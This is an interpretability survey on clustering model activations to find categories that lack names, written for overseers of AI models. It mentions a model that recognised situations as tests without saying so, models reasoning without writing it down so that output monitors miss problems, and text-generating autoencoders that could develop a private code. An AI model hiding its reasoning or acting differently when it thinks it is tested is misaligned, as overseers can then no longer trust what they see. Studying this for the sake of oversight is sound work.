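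Another approach is to check stability by clustering many random subsamples with the same k, measuring how well the partitions agree on the inputs they share, for instance with NMI, and preferring values of k that give close agreement. In the example, this correctly rejects k = 3, because some subsamples divide the animals by time of day and others divide the vehicles. But it can't choose between two clusters and four, since both come out the same every time. Stability also doesn't show that a boundary is real. If enough numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, k-means with k = 2 will split them near 0.5 in every subsample.

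Estimates of k, the number of clusters, are imperfect even for datasets with well-defined classes. Vaze and colleagues used an existing method that estimated 231 categories for photographs of 200 bird species, and 230 for photographs of 196 kinds of car. An error of about a sixth may be harmless when someone already knows what the categories should look like, but if the categories were unnamed, nobody could tell which 30 or so clusters were surplus.

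### Why rare categories disappear

A category with few members may not get a cluster of its own even if it is far from everything else. k-means minimises a sum over points, so a rare category contributes little to that sum.

Suppose N points form a round Gaussian cloud with variance v in every direction, and r points of a rare category lie at a distance D from its centre. k-means has one spare centre. Placing it on the rare points saves about rD². Using it to cut the cloud in half saves about 0.64Nv, because the two halves have their own averages. The rare category gets the centre only if

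D > √(0.64 Nv / r)

With 10,000 points in the cloud and v = 1, D has to be more than about 25 standard deviations if there are 10 rare points, and more than 8 if there are 100. If D is smaller, k-means cuts the uniform cloud in two and adds the rare points to one of the halves.

Raising k, the number of clusters, helps eventually, but a feature space with hundreds of dimensions has many directions in which to split the large groups, and each split can take up a centre before the rare points get one. Density-based algorithms don't favour large groups in this way, but they may label a handful of rare points as noise.

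The usual clustering scores change little when a large cluster absorbs a rare category. If a cluster of 10,000 inputs absorbs 10 rare ones, purity falls by about 0.001. Yet overseers may care most about rare categories, such as an unusual kind of input on which a model behaves badly.

Vaze and colleagues also report results on Herbarium19, a collection of pressed plants from 683 species, some far more common than others. k-means on DINO features was 13.0% accurate on the plants, compared with 34.3% on the photographs of 200 bird species. Their own method, which uses labels for about half the classes, reached 45.8% on the plants and 65.7% on the birds. The uneven class sizes probably explain only part of the gap, because the plants also have more than three times as many classes and look quite different from the birds.

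### Asking for several clusterings

If one feature space supports many partitions, an algorithm could return several of them. Kreutz, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, in *Implicit Neural Clustering*, describe this as multi-partition clustering, where each notion of similarity gives its own valid partition of the same data. Animals, for example, can be grouped by species, colour, size or origin. An algorithm can find these partitions by clustering separate parts of the feature vector or by training a separate encoder for each notion of similarity.

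Removing the top principal components, as Vaze and colleagues did, is a simple version of the same idea. In the two-attribute example, removing the first axis leaves only the second, so k-means separates day from night. This works because each attribute has its own direction. If two attributes shared a direction, removing it would remove information about both.

It also can't find the agreement category, which has no direction of its own. Finding it requires adding the product of the two coordinates as a new feature. The product is 3 when the attributes agree and −3 when they differ, so k-means on the product alone separates the two cases perfectly. But a researcher would have no reason to try this product without already suspecting that the combination matters.

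An overseer also can't try every possible clustering. Four groups can be sorted into two clusters in seven ways, and twenty groups in 524,287. The overseer can instead look for a few partitions that each have a low sum of squares and a low NMI with one another, which avoids looking at the same division twice. But this still favours divisions that are large in feature space, so a small one could remain far down the list even if the model relies on it.

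Kreutz and colleagues use a generative model trained so that separate coordinates of its feature vector control separate attributes of an image. They cut each coordinate into intervals where the density of the data is low, so they don't have to choose the number of clusters in advance. To generate images from one cluster, they hold one coordinate within an interval and vary the others at random. Each interval of a coordinate is one cluster, so each coordinate gives a different partition.

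They tried this on simple computer-generated scenes with six known attributes and obtained separate partitions by shape, colour and size, but some of the other attributes remained entangled. They worked out which coordinate controlled which attribute by comparing the intervals with the true labels, which don't exist for an unnamed category. An overseer could still generate images from each interval and look for what they share, but would have to recognise the category by eye.

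## Categories that have no name

The fourth premise is that an overseer who sees a cluster can recognise what it is. How hard that is depends on why the cluster has no name.

Some categories have a name that nobody has applied to the data. One of SeLa's clusters of ImageNet photographs consists of babies, which ImageNet has no label for. The most common label in the cluster is "bassinet", so judged by its labels, it looks like an impure bassinet cluster. Other categories need a phrase rather than a single word. ImageNet has one class for volleyball, while SeLa has separate clusters for indoor and beach volleyball.

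People can also learn some categories from examples without being able to describe them, as a listener may recognize a pianist's playing without being able to say how. There are other categories that people can't learn from any number of examples. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, point to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause large changes in a model's output. One meaningless word in a prompt can have this effect, and nobody has yet found a way to reason about why.

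Overseers can't rely on a feeling of recognition to tell these cases apart, and reverse probing can explain clusters only with existing labels.

### Testing people instead of asking them

Earlier studies showed people a group of images and asked them to name it, or to say whether it seemed meaningful. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, gave people a task with a right answer instead:

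1. Draw ten images at random from the cluster and show them as a reference set.
2. Draw one more image from the cluster and one from outside it.
3. Show these two in random order and ask which fits the reference set better.

The learnability of a cluster X_c is the share of right answers:

C(X_c) = E[h(X̂_c, x_z, x_{1−z}) = z]

Here X̂_c is the reference set, x₀ is the new member, x₁ is the outsider, z is a coin flip that decides which of the two comes first, and h is the participant's answer. The bracket counts as 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. To measure describability, one replaces the ten images with a short text D_c:

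C(X_c, D_c) = E[h(D_c, x_z, x_{1−z}) = z]

Guessing gives 50% on both measures. The outsider can come from anywhere else in the dataset or, in a harder version, from the cluster with the closest average feature vector.

Laina and colleagues tested SeLa's 3,000 clusters of ImageNet photographs and 3,000 k-means clusters of MoCo-v1 features. They sorted the clusters by purity, but with a different formula from the usual one:

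purity = 1 − H / log 1000

where H is the entropy of the 1,000 ImageNet labels within the cluster. A cluster split evenly between ten classes gets 0.67, one split between about 32 classes gets 0.5, and one split between about 63 gets 0.4. They drew ten clusters from each purity band and collected 600 answers per band from paid online participants.

| Purity | SeLa, random outsider | SeLa, similar outsider | MoCo, random outsider | MoCo, similar outsider |
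|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 89.8% | 56.8% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2% | 60.0% | 93.8% | 63.2% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 96.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7% | 63.2% | 98.8% | 64.7% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0% | 65.3% | 100.0% | 63.5% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8% | 63.8% | 99.5% | 64.3% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 99.2% | 74.8% |

For comparison, people scored 99.0% on 20 of ImageNet's own classes with random outsiders.

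The SeLa clusters in the second row have a purity of 0.4 to 0.5, which makes them about as mixed, by ImageNet's labels, as an even blend of 32 to 63 classes. People still recognised new members 94.2% of the time, but only 60.0% of the time when the alternative came from the most similar cluster. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it 88% of the time in the first test and 20% in the second. Agreement between participants, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, fell from 87.7 to 14.9, which suggests that they were guessing rather than sharing a wrong idea.

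The test with random outsiders is too easy to show that people have found the right category. If a cluster contains dogs asleep on grass, someone who has noticed only "dog" will nearly always choose correctly, because most ImageNet photographs show something else. But the harder test is probably too strict, because with three times as many clusters as ImageNet has classes, the most similar cluster often shows the same thing. Even SeLa clusters with a purity of 0.8 to 0.9, which are clearly sensible, scored only 63.8%. Laina and colleagues warn against judging a cluster by this score alone.

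So a low score against the nearest cluster may mean that the algorithm cut a uniform group in two, or that the network separates the two clusters by something people can't see. The second is the limiting case of an unlearnable category, and this test can't distinguish it from the first.

Some evidence suggests that the clusters aren't just accidents of one method. The SeLa and MoCo partitions agreed more with each other (a chance-adjusted NMI of 44.0 out of 100) than with ImageNet's classes (40.7 for SeLa and 37.3 for MoCo). Both networks tended to group dogs by fur, surroundings or activity rather than by breed.

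### Examples against descriptions

If people can learn a category but not describe it, participants should identify its members well from examples and badly from any text. ImageNet's classes provide a baseline for this gap because they already have names. Accuracy on them fell from 99.0% with ten examples to 95.6% with the class name instead. Some participants may not have known what a name referred to. One of the 20 classes was "admiral", a butterfly, and participants who didn't know that may have looked for a naval officer. A gap of three or four points is therefore not evidence that a category can't be described.

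Above a purity of 0.4, human-written descriptions of the clusters scored between 94.3% and 99.0%, about as well as the ImageNet names. Only the lowest band showed larger gaps:

| Purity 0.3–0.4 | Ten examples | Human description | Automatic caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa | 71.8% | 84.2% | 78.7% |
| MoCo | 89.8% | 78.3% | 83.7% |

For SeLa, people did better with descriptions than with examples. Some of these clusters contain blurry or grainy pictures of unrelated things, and the phrase "low quality photo" conveys that faster than ten pictures do. Only the MoCo row might show an indescribable category, since people did 11.5 points better there with examples than with text. But describability always depends partly on who writes the description, and automatic captions did better than the human descriptions for MoCo, which leaves a gap of about six points over ten clusters.

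The study therefore found many clusters that lacked only a label or a phrase, and very little evidence of clusters that are hard to describe. Photographs of everyday objects are also unlikely to produce clusters of the second kind. A model trained on material that people understand less well could have more of them.

### Names written by a machine

Nobody wants to describe thousands of clusters by hand, so Laina and colleagues automated the job. An existing program captioned every image, and a second network turned each caption into a vector, with similar meanings close together. They then chose as the cluster's name the caption s that minimises

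(average distance from s to the cluster's other captions) − (average distance from s to other clusters' captions)

The second term counts against names like "organism", which would fit many clusters.

In the two-choice test, these names did nearly as well as human descriptions, scoring between 90.7% and 98.7% on clusters with a purity above 0.4. The names look worse when read individually. A cluster of things made of felt got a caption about a tennis ball, and a cluster of black circles got "cup of coffee". The 3,000 SeLa clusters received only 2,136 different captions, and 27 clusters shared the caption "biological species perched on a branch".

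In another check, the researchers searched the web for ten images per caption and ran them through SeLa's network. When they paired each image with one found for a different cluster, the network picked the right one 91% of the time, but it placed only 8% of the images in the intended cluster. For the 70 clusters that also had human descriptions, it placed 13% correctly with automatic captions and 18% with human ones. Noisy search results and near-duplicate clusters partly explain these low percentages, but a caption can easily distinguish its cluster from one other and still fail to identify it among all of them.

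Language models can now do the captioner's job. One model reads a sample of a cluster's members, perhaps with some non-members for contrast, and writes a description. A second model then tries to use the description to pick out the members from a set of unseen inputs. This is called detection, and is essentially the describability test with a machine as the participant.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used detection to score descriptions of single neurons in language models. It added three other tests: simulation (predicting how strongly the neuron will respond), input synthesis (writing new inputs that should activate it), and mode classification, for neurons that respond to more than one kind of input. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues conclude that neurons can be described concisely. Clusters may be easier or harder to describe, but they share the problem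 of rare second modes, as in the paper's "Colorado neuron", which occasionally responds to tornadoes.

Suppose a cluster contains 90 texts about Colorado and 10 about tornadoes. A model that reads a few typical members names it "Colorado". In a detection test with these 100 texts and 100 unrelated ones, the name scores 95%, and all ten errors are tornado texts. If the test uses only the members nearest the centre, the name can score 100%. A name that is too broad, such as "American states", would also score well unless the outsiders included texts about Utah. To catch both errors, overseers should draw test members from the whole cluster, including its edge, and some outsiders from neighbouring clusters.

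A high score also means little without a random baseline to compare it with. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, a random baseline scored close to fully trained sparse autoencoders.

A newer approach describes each activation separately, without clustering. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two language models together. The first turns an activation vector into text, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

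The texts read as plausible interpretations, and by the researchers' measures they became more informative as training went on. However, this training doesn't explicitly reward readable or true text, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the texts revealed cases where the model took a situation to be a test but didn't mention this in its output, and other methods supported this conclusion.

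The text has to use existing words, so a vector should be harder to rebuild when its category has no good phrase. A large rebuilding error might therefore point to an unnamed category, although a poorly trained pair of models would produce one too. The overseer would also have to notice that many separate texts were indirectly describing the same thing, which clustering was supposed to detect.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how networks work, and now favours research that can help safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason for the change is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors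 that inspect activations.

### Chess concepts taught without words

An overseer can try to learn a category from examples if words describe it poorly. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can learn unnamed concepts this way from AlphaZero, a model that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

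The researchers didn't use clustering. They looked for directions in AlphaZero's feature space that could explain why it preferred one line of play to another. For each concept they wanted a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activation vector after t moves of the line AlphaZero chose, and zₜ⁻ is the one after t moves of a line it rejected. The chosen line must have at least as much of the concept at every step. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.)

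This produces many vectors that represent familiar ideas or fit only one position, so two filters follow. The first tests teachability. An earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept trains on some of those positions and is then tested on new ones. Its results are compared with those of a version trained on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second tests novelty, keeping a vector only if activations from AlphaZero's games can reproduce it more accurately than activations from human games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both.

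Four top grandmasters then took a three-stage test. They solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The share of answers that matched AlphaZero's rose from 0% to 42% for one player, and from 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44% for the others. Each stage had four puzzles per concept, so the players together matched AlphaZero on 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its moves and 24 of 52 after.

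All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. They also did not run a comparison with random positions for the grandmasters, as they did for the student network, so the grandmasters may have picked up AlphaZero's general style rather than particular concepts.

One player solved none of the four puzzles for one concept at first and two of four afterwards. The researchers describe this concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, combined with exploiting tactical weaknesses. That description fits many chess positions, so it would probably do badly in a describability test. If the player did learn the concept, the examples conveyed something the description leaves out, which makes this a better candidate for a learnable but hard-to-describe category than anything in the ImageNet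 study. Teaching failed for another concept, about playing for space with less material. A player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed it in a later one.

The result depends heavily on the choice of learners, because most people would have scored near zero at every stage. An ordinary overseer might have concluded that the same concepts were unlearnable.

### New words for a model's concepts

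The other way to get around the limits of vocabulary is to add new words. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and models divide up the world differently, and that familiar names hide the difference. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Giving it a new name would remind people that the model's version of sentiment probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out.

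Hewitt and colleagues grant that a long description in existing words may always be able to replace a new name, but they argue that it would be unwieldy. Someone without the word "house" would have to explain the idea every time, and couldn't form "houseboat". This argument is only about convenience, and an overseer who needs to recognise a category just once can manage with a clumsy paragraph. The point about misleading names seems stronger, since "Colorado" would mislead in this way.

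The method adds one new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding. This resembles adding one row to the table of cluster embeddings in an image generator. Each training example pairs a request containing the word with a preferred response and a rejected one, so the word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones.

To capture a concept of the model's own, researchers had Gemma, a Google language model, score several of its answers to each question, then trained a word on the contrast between the best and the worst. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely" this word, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not" this word. In the one example printed, the "extremely" answer is effusive and the "extremely not" answer is a refusal. A person can use the word to request more examples,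 but still has to learn from those examples what it means.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask the model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven kinds of answer and questioned Gemma about each one. A second model condensed its replies into a description, and Gemma also listed synonyms. To test these, the researchers put the description or synonym into the request in place of the word. The scores show how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each one closed:

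| Kind of answer | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

People had chosen all seven kinds in advance, and the researchers knew the right answers. That makes this a useful check on machine-written names, though not a search for unnamed categories. Gemma completely followed the word for frequent use of "like", while the description achieved less than a third of the effect. This roughly resembles a category that people can learn but not describe.

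The last row shows a different problem. The score measures how wrong the answers are, but not whether they are wrong in the way the trained word was meant to convey. The description of wrong answers therefore beat the trained word, at 127%, by calling for things like a random string of characters or a single random word.

The oddest result came from an early trial, when the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that stood for one-sentence answers and its list included "lack". They then asked it for "a lack answer" to various questions, and its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

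Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. An overseer who saw a cluster named "lack" would expect something to be missing and would be unlikely to think of brevity. But "lack" could still score well on a test in which one model writes the name and another applies it, so names for overseers have to pass a test with human readers.

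## Clustering the activations of language models

Most of the clusters described so far contain images. In a language model, the items to cluster are usually tokens, the words or pieces of words the model splits a text into. At every layer, the model computes a vector for each token that depends on both the token and the surrounding text. Two occurrences of "bank", one meaning the side of a river and the other a business that holds money, can therefore fall into different clusters.

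### Latent Concept Analysis

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, set out the procedure that most later work follows, now called Latent Concept Analysis. They applied it to BERT, an early language model with 12 layers:

1. Run 250,000 sentences from news articles through the model and collect the vectors of about 210,000 tokens at each layer. (They left out grammatical words like "the", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times.)
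2. Group each layer's vectors into 1,000 clusters with hierarchical clustering, always merging the two clusters that add least to the residual sum of squares.
3. Compare the clusters with existing labels, such as parts of speech. A cluster matches a label if at least 90% of its tokens have it.
4. Ask people to name a sample of the clusters.

In the last layer, 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters. No other set of labels matched more than 10%. The matches for all the label sets add up to 886, so at least 114 of the 1,000 clusters matched no label. The true number is probably much higher, because one cluster can match several labels.

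However, the number of unmatched clusters is a poor guide to the number of unnamed categories. Under the 90% rule, a cluster can match a known category while covering only a small part of it. For example, BERT had separate clusters for decimal numbers in percentages and in sums of money, but both match the label "cardinal number". Other clusters have no match only because they mix familiar labels, as when a cluster contains both singular and plural nouns for food and plants.

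Three annotators looked at 279 clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 (87%) meaningful and gave them 174 different labels, 152 of which concerned meaning. For example, BERT had separate clusters for land, sea and flying animals. Another cluster combined mothers, aunts and grannies with housekeepers, maids and nannies, and included "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff. An overseer would want to know about this category, which is easy to describe once seen but isn't in any standard list of labels. The study doesn't test whether BERT's later computation relies on the category.

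The 87% may be too high, because it rests on the annotators' opinion rather than a test of learnability. Dalvi and colleagues say the other 36 clusters may reflect relations that BERT learns but people can't understand, though annotators would also find no meaning in a badly drawn cluster.

The clusters also reflect different properties at different layers. In the lowest layers, many clusters contain words that share a string of letters. Clusters match parts of speech best in the middle and upper layers, and clusters of words that begin a sentence appear only near the top.

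The clusters also had irregular shapes. When Dalvi and colleagues assigned new tokens to the cluster with the nearest centre, the results were inaccurate, and a trained classifier worked better. K-means may have the same problem, because it also assigns each point to the nearest centre.

### The same procedure on program code

In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) used k-means because hierarchical clustering required too many computing resources for their data. They grouped about 310,000 tokens of program code into 350 clusters and compared these with the output of a parser, a program that works out each token's grammatical role.

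In the last layer of CodeBERT, a relative of BERT trained on code, 328 clusters matched a parser label and 22 matched none. The unmatched count falls to 18 if 85% of a cluster's tokens have to share the label, and rises to 36 if 95% do. The 328 matched clusters covered only 36 labels, so most were again subdivisions of a known category. Half of the parser's labels had no matching cluster.

Many of the subdivisions were based on spelling. In about a third of the clusters, at least 80% of the tokens shared a prefix, and nearly as many clusters had a common suffix. One contained variable names ending in "1", such as "tab1", "sum1" and "ans1". Others were based on what the code does, such as a cluster of mathematical functions that included "abs", "max" and "floor".

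Sharma and colleagues tested how much the clusters depend on such surface features by editing programs without changing the programs' behaviour. They measured the overlap between old and new clusters as the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was about 71%. It fell to about 67% when they renamed variables and to as little as 53% when they reordered statements.

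Computer science students named 500 clusters by hand, and then the language model GPT-4o named the same clusters. An expert judged 95.8% of the model's names acceptable. The expert preferred the model's descriptions of meaning to the students' in 83.2% of cases, but preferred its grammatical labels in only 38.4%. These results rest on one person's opinion and don't measure how describable the clusters are. The model also needed to see the surrounding code. Without it, the model called "<" an opening bracket in places where the symbol restricted a type.

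Sharma and colleagues condensed 1,724 raw names into 43 standard tags, and 21 clusters received the tag "Unclear Behavioral Role". An overseer looking for unlabelled categories could start with those 21. But condensing the names may have hidden other unusual categories among the clusters that received an ordinary tag.

### Tokens that belong to no cluster

Hierarchical clustering and k-means, as these researchers used them, put every token in some cluster, whether or not it fits. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, used a density-based algorithm, which can leave tokens out. They studied nine models, including GPT-2 and versions of Llama and Qwen with up to 32 billion parameters. At each layer they did the following:

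1. Take the vectors at 100,000 token positions in 5,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and scale them all to the same length.
2. Reduce each vector to 50 numbers with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours.
3. Find dense regions of at least 50 tokens with HDBSCAN, and treat the tokens outside them as noise.
4. Give each token a degree of membership in each cluster.

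The median share of tokens that fell in any cluster was only about 45%. It dropped from about 65% in early layers to about 40% in late ones. The clusters weren't very distinct either. Their median separation score was 0.27, on a scale from −1 (worst) to 1 (best).

These results suggest that premise 2, that represented categories form separated groups, is true of some categories at best. An overseer who looks only at the dense groups misses more than half of the tokens, and misses the most in the late layers.

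Still, the 45% figure doesn't estimate the share of categories that form groups. A category that covers fewer than one token in 2,000 has fewer than 50 members in this sample, so it can't form a cluster however isolated it is. Tokens outside every cluster may also belong to categories that the model represents as directions. But UMAP can make groups look tighter than they are in the original space, so some clusters may be less separate than they seem.

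A language model sorted the clusters by type. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 46% concerned meaning, 45% grammar or word form, and 9% both. In Qwen3-8B, the shares were 40%, 53% and 7%. Cluster names include "month names", "prepositions and conjunctions" and "cricket terminology". Grammar stays prominent through the first half of Llama's layers and the first two thirds of Qwen's. After that, clusters that combine grammar and meaning become more common.

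### Comparing clusters across layers and training stages

To compare two clusterings P and Q of the same tokens, Specht and colleagues use a concept-based alignment score, CBA. It asks whether the two clusterings agree about which tokens belong together:

S_P(i, j) = 1 − ½ Σ_c |P_ic − P_jc|

CBA(P, Q) = 1 − average over all pairs of |S_P(i, j) − S_Q(i, j)|

Here P_ic is token i's membership in cluster c. Suppose one clustering of four tokens is {a, b} and {c, d}, and the other is {a, b, c} and {d}. Both put a and b together, and both separate d from a and b. They differ on the other three pairs, so the score is 3/6, or 0.5.

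By this measure, almost every layer was most similar to the layer directly before or after it. Qwen models of different sizes were similar to each other, but Qwen and Llama were not. Specht and colleagues followed Tulu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, through three further stages of training. The clusters changed most in the first stage, when the model learned from example answers. They changed less when it learned from preferences between answers, and least in the final stage of reinforcement learning, where most layers scored 0.85 to 0.86. Because the scores stayed above 0.8 throughout, Specht and colleagues suggest that most concepts form before these stages.

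Tokens that belong to no cluster can inflate those scores. Each has a row of zeros, and the formula treats any two such tokens as perfectly similar. If membership is all or nothing, there are many small clusters, and each clustering leaves out 55% of the tokens, two unrelated clusterings score about 0.63. Under the same assumptions, two clusterings that leave out the same tokens but group the rest in unrelated ways score close to 1. Real memberships come in degrees, so the effect may be milder, but part of a score of 0.85 could reflect agreement about which tokens to leave out.

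Matching individual clusters gave more mixed results. Clusters from the models at the first two of these stages formed sensible pairs in layer 14, such as month names with month names, but one of the closest matches in layer 15 paired "Name beginnings" with "Equality symbols".

### Codebooks and signs

Hierarchical clustering compares every pair of tokens, so 200,000 tokens require 20 billion comparisons. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) proposes VQLC, a method that needs less computation. It learns a codebook, a list of about 400 vectors that act as cluster centres. A small network slightly reshapes each token's vector, VQLC replaces the result with the nearest codebook entry, and another small network is trained to reconstruct the original vector from that entry. As in k-means, each entry moves towards the average of the vectors assigned to it. VQLC moves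 entries that stay unused for too long to positions near tokens that the codebook fits badly.

They measured the cost on a Qwen model:

| Method | Tokens | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical clustering | 100,000 | 3.5 hours | – |
| Hierarchical clustering | 200,000 | – | 229 GB |
| k-means | 500,000 | 7 minutes | 17.5 GB |
| VQLC | 500,000 | 9 minutes | 2.5 GB |

VQLC uses little memory because it processes tokens in small batches. k-means can also work in batches, so the comparison with k-means is less decisive than the one with hierarchical clustering.

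*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a codebook to predict the vectors at one layer from those at a lower layer, such as layer 12 of BERT from layer 8. This should favour distinctions that the network carries forward. But the part that makes the prediction also receives the original lower-layer vectors, so it doesn't have to rely on the codebook. Tripling the codebook from 400 entries to 1,200 didn't add many categories, as the effective number in use rose only from 139 to 185.

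Fourteen participants saw only a word cloud for each of 19 film reviews and guessed whether the model had called the review positive or negative. They were right 78% of the time with word clouds from the cross-layer method and 54% of the time with those from hierarchical clusters, which is barely better than chance.

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) group tokens without any training. They run each token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and record only the sign of each number in its vector. Tokens with similar sign patterns form a neighbourhood, which they then split using the positions where the tokens' signs differ. The neighbourhood of "France", for example, splits into names for its capital and names of other countries. A token can belong to many groups, so the groups aren't a partition and avoid some of a partition's limits.

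Depending on the model and layer, this gave between 37,000 and 682,000 concepts. At one minute per concept, an overseer would need more than 11,000 hours to review the largest set. The groups typically contain about 20 tokens, mostly related words, because the method reads each token without context. The signs detect a group's own members almost perfectly, but this is partly circular because the signs also defined the group. The result for randomly initialised models is more informative, because there the signs could detect at most 11 of 175 concepts that people had chosen.

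### Clusters of whole texts

Overseers usually care more about whole requests and answers than about single words. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) come closer to analysing whole texts in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*. Their method, LACOAT, uses clusters to explain individual predictions. They worked mostly with BERT-like models further trained to classify texts, for instance film reviews as positive or negative. These models put a special marker in front of each text and classify the text from the marker's vector, which therefore acts as a summary. LACOAT clusters these summary vectors along with the vectors of words.

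In the last layer of RoBERTa, one of these models, 95% of the clusters came almost entirely from reviews of one class, compared with 78% for BERT and 67% for Llama-2, which was given instructions but no extra training. The clusters therefore mostly follow a label that people had already given the model. But there are finer distinctions within each class, and the clusters that mix classes can be useful. When BERT mistook a negative review for a positive one, the review's cluster contained both praise and complaints, which could have warned someone that the prediction was unreliable.

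An assistant's open-ended answer is very different from a classifier's summary of a film review. Yu and colleagues didn't cluster such answers, and neither did Dalvi, Sharma or Specht and their colleagues. The nearest example is the 2025 work on "thinking models" that used a small sparse autoencoder to sort sentences by type of reasoning.

### Removing and adding a cluster

If a model uses a cluster's category, removing it should change the output. In their work on LACOAT, Yu and colleagues took the cluster most relevant to each prediction and subtracted its mean vector from the text's summary vector in RoBERTa's last layer. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length:

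| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Predictions changed | Changed by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The effects on sentiment and toxicity are large, but the random-vector control is weak. For film reviews, the relevant cluster is usually the one that contains the summary vector. Subtracting the cluster's mean removes everything the vector shares with the rest of the cluster, which leaves the classifier with little information and an accuracy not much better than chance. A random vector leaves the original vector in place and, in hundreds of dimensions, barely affects the direction the classifier depends on. A fairer control would subtract the mean of another cluster from the same class. If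 that changed just as many predictions, the effect would come from the class label and not the particular cluster.

Yu and colleagues suspect that the information relevant to the third task is spread over several clusters. It could also lie in the differences between members of one cluster, which subtracting the mean does not change.

The test of VQLC is gentler because it removes only the part of the vector along the cluster's direction. Removing that part changed RoBERTa's confidence about film reviews by 0.49 for VQLC, 0.50 for k-means and 0.48 for hierarchical clustering. In Llama-2, the changes were 0.06, 0.02 and 0.04. VQLC had the largest effect in six of nine comparisons, but the effect varied far more between models than between clustering methods. RoBERTa had received extra training on the task and Llama-2 had not, so the large effects may depend on training that organises the last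 layer around the label.

Garg and colleagues measured the effect on a separate classifier they had trained on the model's vectors. For RoBERTa on film reviews, removing the cross-layer concept lowered the classifier's accuracy to 6%. With two classes, a classifier that had only lost information would be right about half the time, so the change reversed most of its answers. The model's later layers play no part in the test, so it shows only that the vectors contain something a classifier can read. Across 12 combinations of model and task, the cross-layer method had the strongest effect in five and ordinary hierarchical clustering in three.

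Nalagatla and colleagues changed activations while the model was running. Reversing a concept's signs lowered the model's scores for the related words. Reversing the same number of other signs, a better control than a random vector, had no effect. But pushing the signs further towards the concept didn't make the model write about it.

To do that, they needed a different pattern, which they took from the matrix that turns the model's final vector into scores for the next token. They added it to the attention layers in the middle of the network. The resulting text was fluent and included the chosen concept 60% to 77% of the time, as judged by a language model. Gemma continued "Yesterday I went to the" with a supermarket when the concept was food and with a hospital visit when it was emotion.

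The signs that best detected a concept were almost unrelated to those that produced it. If the same is true of clusters, adding a cluster's mean may fail to produce its category even where subtracting the mean suppresses it. But the region centres that Shafran and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B gave good control over continents, so whether adding the mean works probably depends on the category and the layer.

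### Clustering how a model learns

Clusters of activations show which tokens a finished model represents similarly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) instead clusters tokens by how the model learned to predict them. A model's average loss, which measures its prediction errors, usually falls smoothly during training. This can hide many sudden improvements, because they happen at different times for different tokens.

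Their method, POLCA, picks directions in the space of the model's weights, chosen because the loss curves sharply along them. It then works out how much of each token's change in loss came from movement along each direction. For token x and direction b, the change between two saved versions of the model is roughly

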